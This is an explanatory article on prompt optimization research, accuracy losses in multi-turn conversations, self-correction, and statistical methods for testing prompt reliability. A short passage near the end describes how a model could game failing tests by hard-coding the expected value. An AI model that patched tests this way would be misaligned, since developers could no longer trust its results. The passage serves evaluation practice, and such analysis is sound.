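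The researchers then trained a prompt writer on only the two AIME problems where the choice of prompt mattered most. Its prompt raised the score on AIME 2025 to 54.0 percent. The prompt contained no mathematics, and its main instruction was to think aloud at length, including doubts and dead ends. But training on another pair of problems gave 50.1 percent, and training on one particular problem lowered the score to 45.0 percent. On IFBench, where one good prompt suits most questions, using fewer training questions made the result worse. Training on a few problems that are sensitive to the prompt can therefore help when a search on varied problems would otherwise fail, but the result depends heavily on which problems are chosen.

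### Training on wrong answers

If an optimizer learned the content of a task from its training cases, wrong answers in those cases should ruin the prompt. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, on three sets of questions:

- GPQA Diamond, which contains expert-level science questions.
- Web of Lies, which contains puzzles about who is telling the truth.
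- Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operations.

Each search started from a plain sentence such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and went through 30 training questions, three at a time. In some searches, the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. For science questions they used the next option in the list, and for arithmetic questions they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer.

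They compared correct and wrong training answers four times on each set, once for each combination of two ways of writing revisions and two ways of accepting them. The optimizer either adopted every new prompt untested, or wrote three candidates per round and adopted the best only if it beat the current prompt on validation questions. Wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the twelve comparisons.

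How much weight this result deserves depends on the experiment's power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Melcer and colleagues calculated the power to detect a large effect, equal to 0.8 of the standard deviation between searches. It was 0.79 for a comparison using the untested version, with 30 searches on each side, and 0.12 for one using the validated version, with only 5 on each side. On any one set of questions, the probability that at least one of the four comparisons would detect the effect was 0.96, assuming it was equally large in all four.

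So wrong answers probably caused no large loss of accuracy, though a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The comparisons with validation provide very little evidence by themselves. In one exploratory comparison, on Multistep Arithmetic, accuracy fell when the validation set also contained wrong answers. That makes sense, because an optimizer that scores prompts against wrong answers may select the wrong prompt.

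Melcer and colleagues conclude that revisions mostly teach format and general working habits, such as reasoning in steps or answering briefly enough to stay within the length limit. Another result supports this: a model told to improve the prompt, but shown no training questions, still raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Searches that used training questions did better still on Multistep Arithmetic, and also did better on Web of Lies. On Web of Lies, searches that adopted new prompts without testing them did worse when the training answers were missing, but not when they were wrong. Perhaps even a wrong answer shows the model writing the prompt what a finished answer should look like.

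One of the best Web of Lies prompts improved accuracy by falsely telling Claude that the puzzles always have definite answers. Without that instruction, Claude answered "unknown" too often. The instruction came from a search in which a second model judged the answers, and that model gave a definite answer about whether all three characters in a puzzle were truthful when the facts left one of them undetermined. The false rule still raised the average because "unknown" is rarely correct, but it steers Claude away from the right answer whenever that answer is "unknown".

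### Which edits help which tasks

Format and working habits are broad categories, and the same edit might help one task and hurt another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) looks for such differences in records of real searches. Its main analysis covers 2,095 DSPy steps, each with the prompt before and after an edit and the change in accuracy. GPT-4o rated every prompt on features such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant material, and the researchers compared edits that increased a feature with edits that didn't.

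The study made 60 comparisons between features and types of task, of which about three would look significant by chance alone. Eleven looked significant, and two remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both concern tasks with a strict sequence of operations, such as joining the last letters of several words. On these tasks, edits that added redundant or irrelevant material were associated with changes in accuracy about 6 percentage points worse than for other edits, while edits that added reminders to monitor one's own reasoning were associated with changes about 6 points better.

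Gong and Wen also report that more complex instructions tended to accompany drops in mathematics accuracy, but those results were not statistically significant after the correction. The models already solved 97 percent of the problems before the edits, so their accuracy could fall much further than it could rise.

The study can't establish that any particular edit caused a change, because an optimizer usually alters several things at once and may add reminders when a prompt is doing badly. However, Agrawal and colleagues tested irrelevant material experimentally by running GEPA in reverse, looking for additions that would lower accuracy without contradicting the task or removing anything the model needed. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, how long the Nile is, and how dolphins sleep. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 percent over 150 runs.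 GEPA searched for the most damaging additions, so ordinary clutter is unlikely to do as much harm. But someone who adds to a prompt after every failure has a reason to check whether old additions still help.

### Do the gains build on each other?

When Melcer and colleagues extended some prompt searches from 10 rounds to 100, accuracy on the training questions was about the same at the end as after the first 10. They note that the original OPRO experiments, which used earlier models, showed steady improvement over many rounds. They attribute the difference to modern models writing a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt, which leaves less for later rounds to add.

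*RLPE* (reinforcement learned prompt engineering; Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained a small open model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. In training, the small model received ten of gpt-oss-20b's answers, marked right or wrong, and wrote a prompt. Its reward was gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt.

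On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the trained writer's prompts raised the task model's accuracy from about 35 to 52 percent, while prompts by the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 45. On PlanBench, where the model plans how to stack blocks, the trained writer's prompts raised accuracy from about 5 to 47 percent, but prompts by Claude Opus 5, another large 2026 model, raised it to 58. The task model ran at a low reasoning setting, and the researchers had chosen tasks where more reasoning helps, so many of the gains may be another case of a model that can do a task but doesn't.

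Singhal and colleagues then showed each writer the task model's new answers and had it revise its own prompts. Every writer except the small model before training gained less than 3 points on every task. That model gained about 9 points on PlanBench. Its original prompts were weak, and one of the ten was unusable and scored zero.

Revising another writer's prompt could raise scores more than revising one's own. When all the writers revised the untrained model's Enigmata prompts, the trained writer's revisions raised the score by 9.6 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's by 2.8 and Opus 5's by 2.0. A writer probably puts most of its useful ideas into its first prompt, so when a person's revisions stop helping, a different model or a colleague might make a better next revision.

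The experiment covered only one round of self-revision, so many rounds might still bring slow progress. Repeated searching can also help by producing more candidates to choose from. On PlanBench, ten untested prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 44 percent. GEPA and TextGrad, which used Sol to write candidates and chose the best one on the validation questions, found prompts that scored 51 and 52 percent. Melcer and colleagues similarly found that, on Web of Lies, writing five candidates per round and keeping the best clearly beat adopting every prompt untested, but testing a single candidate per round did not.

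### Does a refined prompt work on another model?

Zhang and colleagues repeated their searches on Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheaper model. On HelpSteer2, where all six optimizers had helped Haiku, only one helped Nova Lite, by 2.1 points. On Feedback-Bench, four optimizers helped Nova Lite, up from one with Haiku. Across all four tasks, 14 of Nova Lite's 24 average scores were lower than the unoptimized prompt's. The researchers recommend repeating the headroom test after every model update, since a new model may already do by default what the old one needed a prompt to do.

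Those searches started afresh on each model, so they show that the benefit of searching depends on the model, but not how well a finished prompt works on a different one. When Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts refined on Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, its average rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts GEPA had refined on GPT-4.1 Mini itself and 6.1 for prompts TextGrad had refined there. Gao and colleagues' two-problem prompt also improved a larger model in the same Qwen family.

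Skill at writing prompts transferred less evenly. Singhal and colleagues gave their trained prompt-writing model answers from five new task models and had it write new Enigmata prompts for each. The larger gpt-oss-120b gained 12.3 points on average and GPT-5 nano gained 1.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Google's Gemma 4 lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points.

These results could be explained by prompts helping in two ways. Some instructions explain the task, such as what the second HotpotQA search should look for, and help any model that can follow them. Others correct one model's habit, such as Haiku's preference for prose, so they help only models that share it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason to recheck the corrections first when moving a prompt to a new model.

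### Do stronger prompts also vary less?

A prompt that raises the average might also make the results steadier. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim a general law of this kind in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They had a model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, some with typos, irrelevant background or vaguer wording. Another model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had less spread in their grades across the eleven wordings. In a straight-line fit, this spread accounted for 70 percent of the variation in average grades.

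Much of that relationship could arise from the grading scale. Suppose ten wordings score 90 and one scores 30. The average is 84.5 and the standard deviation about 17. If the last wording also scored 90, the average would be 90 and the standard deviation zero. One bad answer lowers the average and increases the spread, while near the top of the scale an unusually good answer has little room to raise both. The 12,000 instructions also describe different tasks, and easy ones probably get high, steady grades under almost any wording. That wouldn't show that improving a prompt makes grades on a hard task steadier.

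The researchers' second experiment is more informative because it changes the prompts while keeping the tasks the same. A program added technical terms to the prompts, along with explicit directions about what to do and how to format the answer. The table shows the model judge's grades for 2,000 samples per task.

| Task | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
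|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The spread fell on all six tasks, so specific instructions seem to make answers more uniform. But average grades also fell on the two tasks with the largest relative drops in spread. Xie and colleagues suggest that for medical questions the steadier answers are worth the small loss. That depends on whether the worst answers improved, which an average and a standard deviation can't show. A judge's grade also doesn't establish that an answer is medically accurate.

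The spread in this study comes mostly from differences in wording, so it doesn't show how much results vary when one fixed prompt is run repeatedly. A developer who has settled on a final prompt needs to know that run-to-run variation, and can measure it only by running the prompt many times on the same cases.

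## Does telling the model to try again in the same conversation work?

When someone types "that's wrong, try again", the wrong answer stays in the text that the model continues, so the model may build on that answer instead of avoiding it. A prompt optimizer, by contrast, starts every run afresh.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another method. With the old code still in the conversation, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new program and introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the model's previous answer, it wrote correct code.

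They call this context pollution. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 answers that GPT-5.2 gave in 150 real conversations. Haiku flagged 14 percent of the answers, and 39 percent of the conversations contained at least one flagged answer. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to the content or style of an earlier answer after the user tried to change it. The researchers checked only some of the flags by hand, so 14 percent is a rough figure.

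Earlier answers can also be useful. In the same study, hiding all of them made later replies somewhat worse. Replacing each with a one-sentence summary often gave better replies than keeping the full text.

### One request spread over several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared a model's success rate when it received the same information all at once and in pieces over a conversation. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The split version first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready. Later messages add his speed, his target and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will probably say three hours, and then has to change its answer to five to account for the melting.

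The researchers split 600 instructions this way and tested 15 models on six kinds of task. They ran each instruction ten times in each setting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The table shows average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
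| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, listing the pieces in one message preserved 95 percent of the original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Spreading the pieces over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39 percent. The fall from 90 to 65 percent cited in the paper's introduction can't be an average over the six tasks, since even the best model averaged only 78 with the original instruction.

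The simulation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could make several attempts in the split setting. It still did worse than with a single attempt at the full instruction.

Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to lower reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores for an instruction, and unreliability as the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Splitting the instruction reduced aptitude by 16 percent on average and raised unreliability by 112 percent.

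These measures are coarse for the four tasks scored pass or fail. With the usual percentile calculation, any instruction with two to eight successes in ten runs scores 100 on both measures. If an instruction went from ten successes to two, its success rate would drop from 100 to 20 percent, but its aptitude would stay at 100. The small loss of aptitude shows that the models could usually still do the task on some runs, but it is little evidence of how often they did.

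Lowering the temperature helped much less in conversations than in single prompts. With the full instruction, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. With the split instruction, it was still 29.7 when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at temperature 0. One different token in an early answer can change the next user message, which makes two runs of the same conversation diverge.

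### Repeating everything, or starting again

A user who notices the trouble can restate the whole request. Laban and Hayashi tested this on the four pass-or-fail tasks. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the request one piece at a time. Adding a final message that repeated all the pieces in the same conversation raised the average to 76.6. When GPT-4o received the full list of pieces in a new conversation, it averaged 90.9.

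The last two prompts contain the same information, so the 14-point difference must come from the conversation before the restatement. Starting a new conversation removes that text, so Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and to take the result to a new conversation. They should read the result first, because it may include details the model invented.

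Restarting may help less with requests that have already failed, since those are probably harder than average. The simulated user also never told the model that an answer was wrong and only added missing details, so the experiment is closer to explaining a request gradually than to complaining about a mistake.

In a smaller test with 31 instructions, even splitting an instruction across two messages made both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much less reliable. But neither model did noticeably worse at translation when the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, probably because new sentences rarely change how earlier ones should be translated.

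If missing details cause the trouble, a fuller first prompt should prevent some of it. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts with prompts that specified the model's role, the context and the answer's format. The short prompts scored 5.67 out of 8 and the fuller ones 7.50. Letting the model ask questions before answering gave 6.67 and took about twice as many turns. This is weak evidence, because the study used only four tasks and the people who ran the models also scored the answers.

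### Newer models still lose accuracy

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task with five models. GPT-4o, which Laban and Hayashi had also tested, scored 19 points lower when the information arrived in pieces. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16. All runs used temperature 0, so the study doesn't show whether variation between runs has decreased. The 1,000-token limit on replies may have held back models that reason at length.

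The researchers then replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points. Splitting the instruction had lowered scores by about 19 points on average, so the earlier answers seem to explain only part of the loss. But the replacement also deleted useful work, and scores for writing code fell by 13 points.

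The average conceals large changes in both directions. On the pass-or-fail tasks, removing the earlier answers turned 51 percent of the failures into successes and 15 percent of the successes into failures. If a change repairs a share *r* of failures and spoils a share *h* of successes, a success rate *p* becomes

$$p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)\,r,$$

which is higher than *p* only when *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). With these figures the limit is about 78 percent. If the two shares stayed the same, removing the old answers everywhere would help a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time and harm one that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

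Li and colleagues also replaced one answer at a time in conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 48 percent of the conversations graded pass or fail, at least one replacement turned failure into success. Some of these reversals were probably luck, because each conversation had about six answers to replace, and when the researchers reran 60 of the strongest effects twice, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs. The answers that mattered were no more likely to be recent than old, so a user can't rely on deleting the latest reply to remove the harmful one.

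Two more papers find similar losses in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions that require combining several facts, and accuracy fell in conversation whether or not the model could search for documents. One model led another by 5.1 points when the question came all at once, but the lead disappeared in conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) is closer to how people ordinarily complain to a model, because its simulated users also reject answers and revise their requests. Models performed worse than they did with single prompts for the same tasks, and the loss could persist or grow as the conversation continued.

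Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the loss in performance to a gap between what users mean and what the model infers. They report that a method designed to close this gap recovers much of the loss. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on earlier answers, because a model that misreads an incomplete request will write a wrong answer, which then remains in the conversation.

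### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

People often give feedback that adds no information. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b revise their answers over twelve turns. The tasks covered scientific ideas, code and difficult mathematics, with 50 of each. Vague feedback was a request to improve or refine the answer, while specific feedback was a request for a particular quality, such as faster code or a more practical idea.

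After the first turn, the model's input contained only its latest answer and the new instruction, not the original task. This setup is harsher than an ordinary conversation, so the results may not fully apply to one.

The stronger models wrote their best code on the first turn. When the prompts asked for faster code, about 90 percent of Claude's programs passed the tests at first, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. When the feedback was vague, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Much of the collapse probably happened because the models could no longer see the task, and a model that doesn't know what a program has to do may remove something the tests require. The decline would probably be slower in an ordinary conversation, where the task stays visible.

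Ideas changed most in the first few turns. When Claude was asked for more novelty, one of its ideas about ocean currents rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 for originality by the third turn but fell from 5 to 1 for feasibility. By the twelfth turn, it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Requests for practicality had the opposite effect and brought Claude's ideas close to the top score for feasibility by the eighth turn.

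In mathematics, most of the new correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12, mainly when the prompt asked the model to explain each step in more detail. Averaged over all prompts, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9 to 40.5 percent. With requests for more detail, it ended at 82 percent.

That last figure needs independent confirmation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved few of these problems at first and no longer had access to the problem while revising. A Gemini model with access to the correct solution graded all twelve attempts together. Using a program to compare only the final answers would show whether the longer explanations had influenced the grading.

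Vague feedback could also lead Claude to change a correct answer to a wrong one. On one problem, where the correct threshold was 14, Claude answered 15 for two turns, 14 for the next four, and 15 again for the last six. Only a user who already knew the answer would have had an obvious reason to stop at the third turn and report a success.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) distinguishes between feedback that a model generates from its own knowledge and feedback that adds outside information, such as the result of running a program. Intrinsic self-correction means revising an answer using only the model's own feedback. In a typical setup, which *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses, the model receives its previous answer and a critique written by a model. The prompt tells it to fix any errors the critique found and otherwise keep the original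 logic.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that models told to try again often failed to improve their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. It also pointed out that some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

Javaji and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krishna and colleagues in which even neutral prompts such as "Are you sure?" reduced accuracy and increased overconfidence. But they also cite gains of 5 to 40 points for Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model critiques and revises its own work. The results probably depend on whether the model can find the flaw by rereading its answer. It can notice that a letter is too long this way, but to notice a wrong calculation, it has to do the calculation correctly, which it has just failed to do.

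The formula for removing earlier answers applies here too. If "Are you sure?" makes a model correct 30 percent of its wrong answers and abandon 10 percent of its right ones, the question raises accuracy only when fewer than 75 percent of the answers were initially right. A fair test therefore has to ask the question after every answer, including the correct ones.

Models trained to reason at length already review their work before they reply, but the two that Laban and Hayashi tested, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others when the request was split across several messages. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for unsupported assumptions. *More Yap Less Meaning* examined self-correction in small models, including reasoning models, and found that longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy. Hard problems also lead to longer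 reasoning, so this doesn't prove that the length caused the errors. Neither result shows whether a large reasoning model from 2026 benefits from being asked to check its answer.

### When the user already knows the answer

Telling a model "wrong, try again" gives it information. Suppose a guesser knows nothing about a four-option question but never repeats an option. The chance of being right on the first try is 1/4. The chance of being wrong first and right second is 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/4. The same is true of the third and fourth tries, so the guesser's total chance of success rises by 25 percentage points with each try.

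| Chance of having found the answer by | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser who never repeats an option | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Guesser who may repeat an option | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Model that is right 60% of the time, then guesses without repeating | 60% | 73% | 87% | 100% |

The improvement to a perfect score in the bottom row comes entirely from the user's feedback, not from the model correcting itself. Each time the user says "wrong", one option is ruled out, and after three of these only the correct one remains. The model's success rate on a new question is still 60 percent.

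Telling the model that its answer is wrong reveals less when the question has no listed options, because ruling out one number leaves many others. More helpful feedback soon offsets this. With replies of "too high" or "too low", a guesser can find any whole number from 1 to 1,000 within ten guesses. A hint such as "you forgot the melting" reveals even more, because it identifies the missing step.

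A user can also leak the answer without giving a hint, by complaining only when the model is wrong. The conversation then always ends on a correct answer, as it would have if a user who knew the answer had stopped Claude at 14. To measure the complaint's effect, the user would have to complain after correct answers too, or fix the number of turns in advance and score only the last answer.

Some feedback helps without requiring anyone to know the answer. In one coding run by Javaji and colleagues, Llama's program failed on the fifth turn because it used an undefined name, and on the sixth because it left a quotation unclosed. Python reports both errors when the program runs, so a developer could pass the messages on to the model even for a task nobody has solved. The researchers used their test results only for scoring and didn't show them to the models, so the experiment doesn't measure how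 much such messages would have helped.

Failed tests can also leak answers. If a test reports that the program should have returned 42, the model can add a line that returns 42 in that one case. A developer who uses tests as feedback therefore needs held-out tests to measure whether the program works. New facts from the user aren't leaks if a real customer would supply them too, such as "My budget is 800 euros" when the first request left the budget out.

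## How many successes would show a 100 percent success rate?

No number of correct answers on a held-out test proves that a prompt always works, though one wrong answer shows that it doesn't. A model that fails once in a million runs will pass almost any test a developer can practically run, and its results will look the same as those of a model that never fails. A test can rule out high failure rates, but ruling out lower rates takes more runs.

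### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the runs are independent and each fails with probability *q*. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If that chance is very small for some value of *q*, a clean record is evidence against that value. Statisticians usually reject the values that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest failure rate that remains is

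$$q_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that a model with a 99% success rate produces this record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | almost 0% |

A prompt that fails about one time in seven could still succeed 20 times in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is at least 99 percent takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99.9 percent takes 2,995. Each additional nine takes about ten times as many runs.

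The 95 percent confidence means that someone who always follows this rule will set the upper limit on the failure rate too low at most 5 percent of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular prompt's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on how reliable such prompts usually are.

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports that an event with a probability of 0.5 percent has a 0.67 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 trials, so even 1,000 runs without a failure don't prove that the true failure rate is zero. The same calculations show that requiring a clean record would usually reject a model that meets the standard. A model that fails on 0.5 percent of runs has half the failure rate that a 99 percent standard allows, but it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time.

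A longer test can allow one failure. If a developer plans 473 runs and accepts at most one failure, passing also supports a success rate of at least 99 percent. The same model now passes 32 percent of the time. The developer has to fix both numbers before starting, because extending the test after seeing a failure changes the probabilities.

A record with no failures, however long, can't show that failures are possible either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for harmful outputs. In one setting, a sample of a model's answers contained nothing harmful, so the lower bound on the rate of harmful answers was zero. When the true rate is small, it can take a very large sample to get a lower bound above zero.

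### When the usual error bar disappears

People often report a success rate with an error bar based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* runs, the usual 95 percent interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If every run succeeds, *p̂* is 1 and the square root is zero, so the error bar has no width, as if the test had proved a 100 percent success rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this on a real test with 20 questions. They recommend other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval, which still uses the bell curve but is more reliable near 0 and 100 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead.

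| Method | 45 successes in 50 runs | 50 successes in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 82–98% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 78–97% | 93–100% |

The last column starts at 93 percent, although the earlier table implies 94 percent for 50 runs without a failure. The figures differ because these intervals allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, while the earlier table puts the whole 5 percent at one end. The middle column applies to Taelin's A::B contest, where the winning score was 45 of 50.

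Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on 80,000 simulated tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. A developer who needs assurance about a critical task may still prefer the wider interval, because overstating the uncertainty is safer than understating it.

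### One case many times, or many cases once

A developer who can do 300 runs could test one case 300 times or test 300 randomly chosen cases once each. If every run succeeds, the first test supports a success rate of at least 99 percent on that case. The second supports an average success rate of at least 99 percent across all the cases the developer sampled from.

Running one case many times and running many cases once can't replace each other, because they detect different failures. Suppose a prompt always fails on 2 percent of cases and always succeeds on the rest. Repeating one of the good cases 300 times will never reveal the problem, but 300 random cases will almost certainly include a bad one. Suppose instead that every case usually works, but one important case fails 30 percent of the time. A single run of that case will probably succeed, so only repeated runs are likely to expose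 the problem.

Mixed tests are easy to overinterpret. Thirty cases with ten runs each make 300 runs, but if each case either always succeeds or always fails, repeating it gives no information about other cases. The test then has only 30 independent results, so even if every run succeeds, the average failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, not 1 percent. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem with related questions, such as several about one passage, where treating the questions as independent makes the uncertainty interval too narrow.

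*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the test questions are themselves a sample. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions even when the evidence is too weak to say which is better in general.

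NIST also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task were more consistent across runs of the same question but varied more from one question to another. A tester would probably learn more by adding questions to the table task and repeating questions on the logic task.

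### When later cases differ from the tested ones

The limit on the average failure rate applies only if later cases come from the same population as the tested ones. A developer might test a model on 300 support requests from January's records and find that it answers all of them correctly. If the company starts selling in another country in March, the new customers' requests belong to a different population, and the January test is weak evidence of how reliably the model will answer them.

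A simple calculation shows the possible damage. Let *s* be the share of later cases that are of a kind absent from the test, and assume the worst, that the prompt fails on all of them. The failure rate can then be as high as

$$(1-s)\,q_{\max}+s.$$

After 299 runs without a failure, *q*ₘₐₓ is 1 percent. If 5 percent of later cases are of a new kind, the failure rate could be almost 6 percent. More runs on the old kinds of cases can't bring that limit below 5 percent.

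The same restriction applies to detectors of machine-written text. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on false alarms about human authors, but the limit holds only if a new human document is statistically interchangeable with the documents used to calibrate the detector. The paper notes that people can also write text outside that population.

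In the A::B contest, Taelin's test used only rows that needed at most 24 steps, although a twelve-symbol row can need 36. Even 2,995 correct answers on his test would have provided no direct evidence about rows that need more than 24 steps.

Changing the model has a similar effect, since the record applies only to a particular combination of model and prompt. If the provider replaces the model behind a service, the developer has to start a new count even though the prompt hasn't changed.

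### A hundred runs of every question

In their Wharton School study, Meincke and colleagues used both many cases and many runs, asking each of 198 science questions 100 times. They suggest a pass mark of 90 correct runs for uses where people would tolerate a human level of error, and 100 for tasks where no error is acceptable.

The researchers tried four prompts on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with 19,800 runs for each combination of prompt and model. The baseline prompt told the model to give its answer in a fixed form, and a second prompt left out that instruction. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4o's share of passed questions was above or below 25 percent.

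| Prompt | At least 51 correct | At least 90 correct | All 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +21.7 | +11.1 | +5.1 |
| No fixed form | +20.7 | +5.1 | −3.5 |
| "Please" | +20.2 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| "I order you" | +23.7 | +7.6 | −3.0 |

None of the results in the last column differed significantly from 25 percent, the study's figure for guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored significantly below that figure with three of the four prompts, but this doesn't show that it is worse than guessing, because guessing would score far below 25 percent at this mark.

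Removing the formatting instruction hardly changed how many questions GPT-4o answered correctly most of the time, but it reduced the share it answered correctly every time by 8.6 percentage points. A test with one run per question could easily have missed this. The instruction may have made the model's correct answers more consistent or made them easier to score.

The pass marks are based on observed counts, so each question's true success rate remains uncertain. A question with a perfect record could still have a failure rate of 3 percent. A question with a true success rate of exactly 90 percent would reach the 90 mark only 58 percent of the time.

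The choice between "Please" and "I order you" made no significant difference to GPT-4o's overall results at any of the three marks. But its success rate was 61 percentage points higher with "Please" on one question and 63 points lower on another. Gains and losses like these roughly cancelled out across the 198 questions.

Some large differences will appear by chance among 198 comparisons, and the researchers published the ten largest in each direction without correcting for this. Even with a strict correction, 17 of those 20 would remain significant. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is less certain at temperature 0, where runs sent close together could share the same server conditions.

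These swings matter when refining a prompt because an edit that fixes one case can cause failures in another that had always succeeded. Earlier results apply only to the old prompt, so the developer has to run all the cases again after each edit. If the developer picks the best-scoring of many edited prompts, its score also tends to overstate its true success rate.

The study dates from March 2025, and the researchers noted that stronger models already existed and would probably score much higher, so its percentages don't describe current models.

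### Why three passed tests mean more for code

Programmers often trust a short piece of code after it passes a few tests, but the same record is much weaker evidence for a prompt. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with what was likely beforehand. If *θ* is the true success rate, and a test produces *a* successes and *b* failures, then

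$$P(\theta\mid a,b)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,\theta^{a}(1-\theta)^{b}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, which describes how common each success rate is among programs or prompts of that kind. The rest is the probability of the test result at a given success rate. Three successes contribute the same *θ*³ for code and for a prompt, so any difference in the conclusion must come from the prior.

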